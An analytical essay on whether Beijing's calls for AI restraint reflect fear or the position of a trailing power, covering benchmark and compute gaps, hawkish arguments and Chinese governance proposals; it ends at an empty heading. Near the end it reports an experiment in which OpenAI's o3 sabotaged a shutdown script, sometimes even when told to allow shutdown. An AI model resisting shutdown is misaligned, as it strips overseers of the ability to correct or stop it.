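# Calls for AI restraint as a strategy of a trailing power

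## Who is ahead in AI, and what restraint can mean

China's government has long sought talks on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), while American companies have built the most capable systems. A country that is behind may ask for restraint because it fears the technology or because it fears losing. Hawks in Washington, who put keeping the American lead first and distrust agreements with Beijing, mostly say that China fears losing and wants the United States to slow down.

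How plausible that is depends on what Beijing is asking for and how far behind it is. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The leading power is the state ahead in frontier AI, and the trailing power is the state behind. In most writing on the subject, these are the United States and China respectively. Restraint is any limit a state accepts on developing or using AI, and its forms have little in common.

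### Forms of restraint

In a unilateral pause, one side stops advancing frontier AI while the other continues. An example would be an American ban on large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) with no Chinese counterpart. Most one-sided proposals are much milder. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) describes two ways the United States could act alone. Washington could limit what goes into AI research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. Or the companies could keep building but hold finished models back longer for safety tests. The article does not count this second option as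 a slowdown, because capabilities inside the companies would keep growing.

In a mutual pause, both sides stop where they are, so the gap between them stays the same. The campaign group Pause AI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, proposes such a pause under an enforceable international treaty that China would also sign.

A common ceiling allows both sides to advance to the same level and no further. A treaty could, for instance, forbid any training run above a fixed amount of computation. The leader would reach the limit first and have to stop, and the follower could then catch up.

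In a matched slowdown, both sides keep developing AI, but more slowly. For example, both governments could cut the computing power their companies may use for research by the same percentage.

Rules on single uses forbid one application of AI without restricting the development of models. In 2024 the United States and China reached one such understanding, agreeing that a human, not an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, calls this a sensible step in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. But he doubts that it can be a template for other agreements, because he sees no other military capability where both countries would willingly forgo AI.

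Finally, incident reporting requires developers to tell a government when something has gone wrong. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, the largest companies test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and report what they find. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of such laws at about 1% of the cost of training a model. Under an international version, each government would warn the other.

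Incident reporting would require the leading country to give up very little, whereas a common ceiling would require it to stop advancing while others catch up. A speech in favour of "AI safety" could be calling for either, so the term alone is poor evidence of a government's motive.

### Test scores

The size of the gap matters to Americans whether or not they want to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because beyond that, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. The question is hard partly because the size of the lead varies greatly depending on what one measures.

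The most quoted figure comes from the Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The votes are turned into ratings like those used in chess. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the top American model in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, at 1,464. That is a gap of 39 points, or 2.7%. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary, but by the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that the stronger model should win about 56 votes in 100.

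Three years earlier the gap was far wider. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had 1,322 points in early 2023, and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 that May. GPT-4's lead was therefore more than 300 points, enough to win about 85 votes in 100. Hajdari writes that the gap was "more than 1,300 points", but that appears to confuse GPT-4's score with its lead. The early gap may partly reflect which Chinese models were on the site, since Stanford HAI charts ChatGLM-6B, a small model, as the Chinese leader of the time.

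Chinese models had mostly caught up by February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came within five points of the best American model. Since then, the gap on the Arena has ranged from near zero to a few percent.

Two measurements from late 2026 give very different sizes for the American lead in AI. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that on 5 October Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the lead at a record low of 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. He used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a wider gap in late November on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial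 Analysis, where the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, between the two dates, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it also set a record on a separate index. But Artificial Analysis had also revised its method, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests it added, such as one measuring how often a model makes things up. A good part of the contrast probably comes from the choice of tests.

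Even for a single model, the choice of test can make China look level with the US or well behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, counts 35 benchmarks that the Chinese company Moonshot published for its Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Tests also stop separating the best models once they all score near the top, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high place on the Arena partly reflects adaptation to the Arena.

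### Months of lag

A second approach measures the lag in months between the first American model to reach a given score and the best Chinese model, which matched it later. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which are available only through the developer's service. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so this comparison roughly approximates one between the countries, though some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are Western. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a separate figure for cybersecurity.

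Inc. Russia also reports an estimate by the US standards institute NIST for a single Chinese model, and Tom's Hardware cites one by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, for open-weight models in general. McGuire's estimate of eight months, offered before a summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing, is a round figure for the two countries as a whole.

| Comparison | Period | Lag in months | Source |
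|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best US models, many benchmarks | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, many benchmarks | From January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall capability | April 2026 | About 8 | NIST, via Inc. Russia |
| China and the US, overall | 2026 | 8 | McGuire |
| Open-weight models and the frontier | September 2026 | 3 to 6 | Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware |
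| Best open-weight and best closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Mantell and Stewart |
| Released models, then with an allowance for unreleased ones | December 2026 | 7, then 9 | ChinaTalk |

The table does not show whether the lag has shrunk. Epoch's averages of seven and four months compare different groups of models, and the other rows differ in the models and tasks they cover. In a forecast from late November 2026, Tom's Hardware suggested that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because Chinese companies now find it harder to rent American chips and to copy American models. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the lag at "several months or more", which seems about as precise as the spread in the table allows.

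These estimates share two weaknesses. They are based mostly on public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The last row of the table adds two months for this, a personal estimate by the article's author. The estimates also cover only past performance. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a December 2026 podcast script from 80,000 Hours, says that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, and concludes that listeners should expect China to match today's American capabilities in about six months. That conclusion follows only if Chinese developers keep up their recent pace.

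### Computing power and export controls

The gap is widest in computing power, or compute, which is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Washington has tried hardest to control this part of the gap, using export controls that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to the very fast memory that AI chips need. American rules also stop Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its best products to Chinese companies.

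Chinese companies still get American computing power through three routes, according to 80,000 Hours. They buy some of it legally. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips. The Chinese government told companies to hold off, and they bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits. Smugglers also bring in chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. The largest route is renting. A Chinese company barred from buying a chip could still use it in a data centre in Malaysia or Norway, and in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model there. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on such rentals, Tom's Hardware reports.

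Because of these routes, the American advantage in compute depends heavily on what one counts. The ratio is about fifty to one for what each side makes, which fits McGuire's estimate that Chinese production in 2026 would come to about 2% of the computing power of US firms. It is about sixteen to one for what the leading developers can use, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is about seven to one for where chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

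Each count is incomplete. A count by location leaves a chip in Malaysia out of China's share even when a Chinese company uses it. Epoch AI's separate *AI Chip Owners* dataset tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024, but doubts that smuggling can supply the millions needed to close much of the gap. The number of chips also gives little indication of their quality. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

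No consistent data series tracks how the compute gap has changed. Astral Codex Ten put the American advantage at ten to one in 2025, and the later figure of sixteen to one may reflect a different way of counting as much as a real change. The same essay cites projections by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, for the compute each country would add in 2026. The projected ratio was 31 to one without smuggling, ten to one with it, and only about two to one if Washington allowed large sales of good chips. So the size of the gap depends to a fair degree on what the leading power decides. McGuire thinks that closing the loopholes could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.

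### Why the measures disagree

Sixteen times the compute sounds like a crushing advantage and seven months does not. Much of the difference is arithmetic. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous amount of compute, so a lead in time grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. IFP estimates from past trends that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. If that relation holds at other ratios, then

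lead in months ≈ 13 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(16).

Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months. A seven-to-one advantage would give about nine months and a fifty-to-one advantage about eighteen. The conversion is rough, though, and Astral Codex Ten equates just a tenfold advantage with one to two years.

That still doesn't explain why analysts observe a gap of six or seven months rather than the 13 predicted from compute. The usual explanation is diffusion, the progress a follower gets from the leader's published, copied or stolen work. The channel that has attracted most of the attention is distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. IFP estimates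 that distillation closes about 6.5 months of the 13-month gap, which 80,000 Hours likens to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That comparison is consistent with the formula, since a factor of four is two doublings.

The numbers fit together, perhaps better than the evidence justifies. IFP had little to calibrate its estimate on beyond some experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that diffusion as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because followers can also buy older training data at a fraction of the price, pick up ideas from blog posts and steal secrets. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an essay on how Chinese developers keep pace, disagrees that distillation is the major factor. Chinese engineers getting more out of each chip would explain the same discrepancy. ChinaTalk finds this unlikely, because companies with more compute can run more experiments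 and should find more of the efficiency gains. That argument is reasonable, but nobody has directly measured how much each factor contributes.

These figures do not measure how a country uses its models. Astral Codex Ten separates compute, models and applications, and expects China to be strongest in applications, where a somewhat weaker model already used in factories and drones could matter more than a better one answering questions in a data centre. Qian argues that other Chinese strengths often cited as signs of an AI lead have little bearing on frontier capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but without enough advanced chips and memory it cannot turn the extra power into compute.

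## The argument that Beijing wants to slow the leader

As a formal argument, the hawks' suspicion has four premises:

1. China is behind the United States in frontier AI.
2. Restraint costs the leading power more than the trailing power.
3. China would therefore gain from an agreement on restraint, whether it complied or cheated.
4. That gain is enough to explain why Beijing calls for restraint, so nobody needs to suppose that Chinese leaders fear the technology.

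Hawks conclude that Washington should treat the calls as a move in the competition, and not as a sign of shared concern.

Only the last premise is about China's motives. The others are about what China stands to gain, and much of the public debate covers only that. On 14 September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development, President Trump dismissed the idea in a series of posts. Weiss (2026), in *Trump*, an article for the conservative site RedState, reports Trump's claim that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres only helps China. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports a stronger accusation, that China perpetuates the conspiracy. The two accusations differ because China could benefit from an American backlash that it did nothing to cause. Knowing who benefits from a slowdown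 also doesn't settle why Chinese diplomats ask for safety talks.

Writers who discuss Beijing's motives disagree about what it wants. Some say it wants to slow American laboratories. Others say it wants American technology, the power to write global rules, or an agreement it can sign and then break. These charges can all appear in the same article, but they rest on different evidence and predict different behaviour.

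### Slowing American laboratories

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg make the argument most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia where Dodge is a scholar. Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They write that China knows it is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them. In their words, "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage."

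On this view, Beijing's ideal agreement would be one in which both sides promised to pause but only the leader did. But Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese official or document as evidence of this motive. They infer it from China's position in the race, so the charge depends on the premise that advantage explains everything.

Another passage in the paper describes how a "fast-follower" could use a new international organisation to delay the leader. According to a closing note, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing that passage, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of the authors. The sentence about slowing everyone else down is outside that section.

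The claim may be less common than its critics think. McGuire and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, distrust an AI deal with Beijing, but mainly for other reasons. But a handful of writers is too few to show that the claim is rare.

### Access to American technology

McGuire thinks Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. In his account, Chinese leaders worry mainly about falling further behind the United States, and much less about terrorists or criminals using a dangerous model. His main evidence is the official dialogue in 2024, to which he says China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also notes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called those controls the biggest constraint on their AI development.

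Chinese officials connect the two subjects in public. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, complained in a September 2026 article that some countries invoke national security to restrict other countries' access to advanced technology. His complaint fits McGuire's account, but it doesn't show that access is all Beijing wants from a dialogue, since a government frightened of AI could resent export controls just as much.

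McGuire does not expect China to ask for or accept serious limits on AI. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia before he worked on China, and he thinks Beijing would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it has long distrusted. He points to leading Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also argue that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

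McGuire adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but within nine months they had agreed on a crisis hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He thinks that without a similar shock or a much wider American lead, China is "extremely unlikely" to accept meaningful constraints on its ability to close the gap.

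Dodge and Hochberg attribute to China a "strong preference" for international arms control on AI. McGuire describes nearly the opposite, a government that regards arms control as a trap set by stronger powers.

### Authority over global rules

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, published on the national security website War on the Rocks, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that the spread of Beijing's regulatory standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models. American companies would face higher costs and awkward political choices in the same markets. These effects would not depend on American companies training their models more slowly.

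Dodge and Hochberg make a similar charge about the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. They call it a structure "in which Beijing sets the rules". The organisation began work a year later with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Wong and Fedasiuk allow that Chinese engagement may have been "more performative than substantive" so far, but they think Beijing would gain in reputation anyway. That is plausible, since governments often host conferences for the prestige. Counting reputation as a gain also makes the charge hard to test, because almost any diplomatic activity would fit it, even activity that produced no rules.

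### Signing and cheating

Dodge and Hochberg also attribute China's supposed interest in arms control to a plan to break the rules, writing that Beijing "intends to cheat". They argue that when the United States signs a treaty, its courts and regulators generally make American companies comply, while China's Communist Party stands above the courts and can make sure that Chinese companies do not. The same terms would then bind only the United States. They cite as precedents Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

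The German case supports their argument less than they suggest. They acknowledge that other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. More inspectors would not have solved that problem, but the case also does not show that cheating on an AI agreement would go unnoticed.

They think inspectors would have little to find with AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model can switch within a day from legal work to fraudulent emails to protein design without changing anything an inspector could count.

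David Sacks makes the same point. In September 2026 he contrasted AI with the Cold War, when the United States could check what the Soviet Union was doing. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, according to the Associated Press. He concluded that an agreement would hand China "the whole ball game".

Sacks was less dismissive in May, when he thought talks with China were worth exploring, though he expected limited results, and that the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards (Fox Business, *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*). By June he was warning that the United States might "overreact" and hand the technology to China (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

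In September he also told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves if their unreleased models worried them. In the same post, carried in the Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he added that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. It seems odd to worry about letting China win while inviting the two leading American companies to slow down. Perhaps he objects to compulsion, since a company can end a voluntary slowdown more easily than a country can leave a treaty.

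Dodge and Hochberg say that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing power, model weights or engineering talent. Yet their alternative, denying China chips, cloud access, software and talent, also requires knowing where these things go. Denial does have a real advantage, because it works through factories in friendly countries and needs no access to Chinese data centres. But they concede that present controls leak badly, and cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If better tracking could make export controls work, some of it could presumably help verify an agreement too.

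### What each charge predicts

A state should ask for limits if it wants to slow its rival, and for chips and shared technology if it wants access. These goals can conflict, although hawks sometimes present them as parts of one plan. A follower that relies on copying the leader's technology needs the leader to keep advancing, because otherwise there would eventually be less to copy.

| What Beijing is said to want | Who says so | What it should ask for | What would count against the charge |
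|---|---|---|---|
| Slower American laboratories | Dodge and Hochberg | Limits on training or computing power | Showing no interest in such limits |
| American technology | McGuire | Chips, shared models, an end to export controls | Continuing safety talks that exclude export controls |
| Authority over global rules | Wong and Fedasiuk | New organisations and common standards under Chinese influence | Accepting rules that others drafted |
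| A treaty it can break | Dodge and Hochberg | Formal limits with weak inspection | Admitting inspectors to Chinese data centres |

One of Beijing's early statements fits the middle two rows best. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* describes an initiative in which China argued that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, called for open-source AI, and supported discussions on new institutions within the United Nations. Equal rights to develop AI are nearly the opposite of a limit on developing it. Even Dodge and Hochberg, in summarising Beijing's 2025 plan, list cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks but no limit on training.

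The hawks disagree about whether China wants arms control. If it strongly prefers arms control, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, it should be eager to negotiate. If Sacks is right, it will probably not join a treaty at all, and so could not cheat on one. These views could be reconciled if Beijing likes vague commitments that American companies would take seriously but dislikes precise ones with inspections. In that case, the terms of an agreement would be far more informative than Beijing's willingness to discuss one.

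### The same suspicion among supporters of a pause

People who want to stop AI development for safety reasons have also argued about this. In 2023, some participants in online forums on AI risk took new Chinese AI regulations as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty. Sceptics replied that the rules dealt with near-term threats to social stability, and that a country can regulate its nuclear power stations strictly without wanting to give up nuclear weapons.

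One version of the sceptical argument goes further than most hawks do. In this version, Chinese leaders might believe that Washington sincerely feared AI, while their own experts told them the danger was a Western craze. They could then demand major concessions for joining a treaty, for example over Taiwan, and continue their research in secret. They might not even fear retaliation, because a government that expected AI to destroy the world would be unlikely to restart its own programme in response.

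This scenario works only if Chinese leaders are calm about the risks of AI and American leaders are frightened of them. Its defenders assumed that Beijing would listen mainly to Chinese experts, and that those experts were not worried. The second assumption has become harder to defend. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that prominent members of China's AI community took part in the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and joined a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to Carnegie, this made safety a legitimate subject for government attention, though a lower priority than economic growth.

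*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests a proposed AI treaty against the incentives inside Chinese politics and criticizes other writing for treating the signatories as abstract variables. The hawks' four premises have the same weakness. A foreign ministry looking for prestige, a security ministry worried about hacking and a company short of chips could all support the same proposal for different reasons.

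### Replies to the premises

Cooperation advocates have something to say about each premise, though the replies are not equally good.

Few who reject this argument deny that China is behind. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the cause, and thinks the United States should consider working with China. A more direct reply is that a country that is behind has reason to be afraid. According to the Associated Press, Chen also warned, in the article that complained about restricted access, that someone could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to turn software flaws into weapons against China's critical infrastructure.

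If Chinese officials fear American AI in particular, that fear is hard to separate from the pursuit of advantage, because limits on American laboratories would both make China safer in their eyes and improve its position. Hawks would then be right about what Beijing wants but wrong that fear plays no part in it.

Whether restraint hurts the leader more depends on the form it takes. A mutual pause, for instance, would preserve the American lead. Cooperation advocates can also point to China's conduct at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. They include mandatory registration and testing of models, labels for AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots. China's experience is useful evidence that regulation need not be ruinous. But labels and chatbot rules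 burden developers much less than a ceiling on capabilities would, and China's early regulations were meant to protect its controls on information. They are therefore weak evidence that China would accept limits on its best models.

An article in The Wire China questions the motives of American companies. It says they use the supposed lack of concern in China to lobby against regulation at home, by arguing that anything that slows American progress is too dangerous. That may well be true, but the companies' motive doesn't refute the hawks, just as China's interest in catching up doesn't refute Beijing's safety concerns.

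*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. This partly answers David Sacks's objection about what China would gain by cheating, since governments do make agreements with rivals they distrust. But a brake is enforceable only if each side can tell whether the other has applied it. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi need no formal agreement for now and could simply acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. That would leave almost nothing to cheat on, but it would not restrain anyone either.

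The best reply to this argument is that advantage alone may not explain Beijing's calls for restraint, because a government can want to win and also be frightened. The Trump administration is an example. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recalls that the administration came into office opposed to restrictions on the leading laboratories because it wanted them to beat China. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. The administration still wanted to win, but some of its members then began to favour a degree of regulation, and an executive order introduced voluntary government oversight for 30 days before a model's release.

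Dodge and Hochberg's own paper describes an experiment that could frighten a Chinese official. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a sign that controlling the spread of the most advanced AI is "incredibly important", and Chinese officials could reasonably draw the same conclusion.

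None of this shows that Chinese leaders are afraid. The usual rule for updating a belief on new evidence makes clear how little a call for restraint can reveal:

odds of fear after the call = odds of fear before × (chance of a call if afraid ÷ chance of a call if not afraid).

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders would be 90% likely to call for restraint if they were afraid, and 80% likely if they were unafraid but behind. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that they were afraid should raise it to about 53% after hearing the call. Hawks are therefore right to regard such speeches as weak evidence of fear. But their conclusion requires evidence that fear is absent, and the speeches don't provide it.

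Better evidence would be an act that a government without the stated motive would be unlikely to take because it requires a sacrifice. McGuire recommends that Washington keep export controls off the agenda in talks and discuss only safety, which would provide a mild test of this kind. A government seeking chips would have little reason to keep sending technical experts to such meetings, although one seeking prestige might send them anyway.

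## What Beijing has asked for

China's government has published enough proposals on AI since 2023 to check the hawks' charges against its requests. The requests fall into four groups: limits on frontier development, limits on particular uses, sharing and access, and institutions. A request counts as a limit on frontier development only if complying would require a developer to stop building more capable models or build them more slowly. Safety tests are a borderline case because they take time, but a developer whose model passes can continue.

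### The 2023 initiative

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It sets no limit on how capable a model may become or how much computing power developers may use.

The closest thing to such a limit is a request that developers ensure AI "always remains under human control". China also proposes testing AI according to its level of risk, and wants systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Taken literally, the request for human control could be a severe restriction, because developers could not build a very capable system if nobody knew how to control it. But China does not draw that conclusion here or in its later proposals.

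Chinese officials also use the word "control" loosely. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Safety" is similarly ambiguous. ChinaTalk points out that the official English version of the initiative uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety", and that both translate the Chinese word *ānquán*.

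The limits on particular uses are somewhat more definite. China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs, and wants governments to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It asks all countries, especially major ones, only for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, where a limit would require China to give something up.

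Beijing is firmest about access. It demands equal rights to develop AI, open-source sharing, and an end to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which is roughly how it sees American export controls. It had made similar complaints before. In November 2022 China denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development in a position paper on AI ethics, according to ChinaTalk. In July 2023 its ambassador told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building exclusive clubs in pursuit of technological hegemony.

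China supports discussions within the United Nations on a body to govern AI, and it wants decisions to be made by consensus. China could not use a body that worked that way to slow American laboratories unless Washington agreed.

We can't tell from this how far China would feel bound by its own proposals. In 2021 it signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance. ChinaTalk notes that this pledge would have banned some of China's own practices.

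### The action plan and the new organisation

The World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event at which China presents its AI policy, released the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* on 26 July 2025 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). Much of it is about building AI faster. It calls for "bold experimentation", the removal of technology barriers, and quicker construction of power supplies, computing capacity and data centres worldwide.

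Only the tenth point is mainly about safety, and it would not require any developer to stop. In it, Beijing asks for timely risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, shared information about threats, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse.

This plan is hard to reconcile with a wish to slow American laboratories. A government with that aim would be unlikely to call for more data centres everywhere, especially when the United States already has most of the world's AI computing power. Hawks could reply that this part of the plan is for developing countries, which it does mention by name. But China also asks "leading countries in AI" to set up joint laboratories, work together on infrastructure and build shared datasets. These measures would help followers catch up without holding the leader back. China presumably counts itself among the leading countries, so it may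 be making the request partly to advertise its own generosity.

The plan's proposal on sharing is also less radical than it first appears. It calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", which leaves each government free to decide what is sensitive, so Washington could accept that wording and still keep its controls on advanced chips.

On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. The founding members signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the organisation will promote cooperation and help AI develop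 in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

None of those functions involves inspecting a laboratory or limiting a model. Binding the organization's members would also do nothing to slow OpenAI or Anthropic. Besides Russia, the founders include Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

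The organisation might help Chinese companies find customers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina that it is a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI systems and a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She adds that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies have not been particularly successful, and that she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes this one is making progress.

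### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi's keynote at the same conference on 17 July 2026 put more emphasis on safety than Chinese leaders usually had. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". Towards the end he asked for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati says this was his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. He had raised it behind closed doors in January, but in a discussion of future technologies in general.

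Arcesati doesn't think the speech shows that China's leaders share the worry of many Western researchers that a very capable system might pursue goals of its own. Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", and "inherent" could refer to flaws in the models themselves. But human control had a broader meaning in an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's leading theory journal, where it included preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

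Xi compared China's AI to a fine horse that gallops "with both speed and stability", and did not ask anyone to slow down. Right after his remarks on human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Beijing uses for American technology restrictions. He also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised to make a Chinese weather-warning system available to 30 of them.

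Xi's support for open-source AI is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Schaefer notes that Xi renewed this commitment despite speculation that growing risks would lead Chinese companies to abandon open source. Arcesati says media reports suggest Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese models, but she can't tell whether the reason would be safety or a wish to keep know-how at home.

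Chinese ministries released more detailed plans around the time of the speech. One, from the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments, covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes another, on ethics, that calls for managing AI by category and level of risk. The Cyberspace Administration added an initiative on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which includes a section on "respecting diverse governance models".

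The growing attention to safety complicates the hawks' argument. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, writes in DigiChina that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while their own models lagged, and became more outspoken as those models approached the frontier. If talk of safety were simply the tactic of a country that is behind, one might expect them to have been more outspoken when China was further behind. But AI also became more dangerous over the same years, which would have alarmed Beijing whatever its position in the race. Lu suggests another motive, that a country claiming to lead the world on AI has to engage with the concerns of others.

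### The Geneva talks

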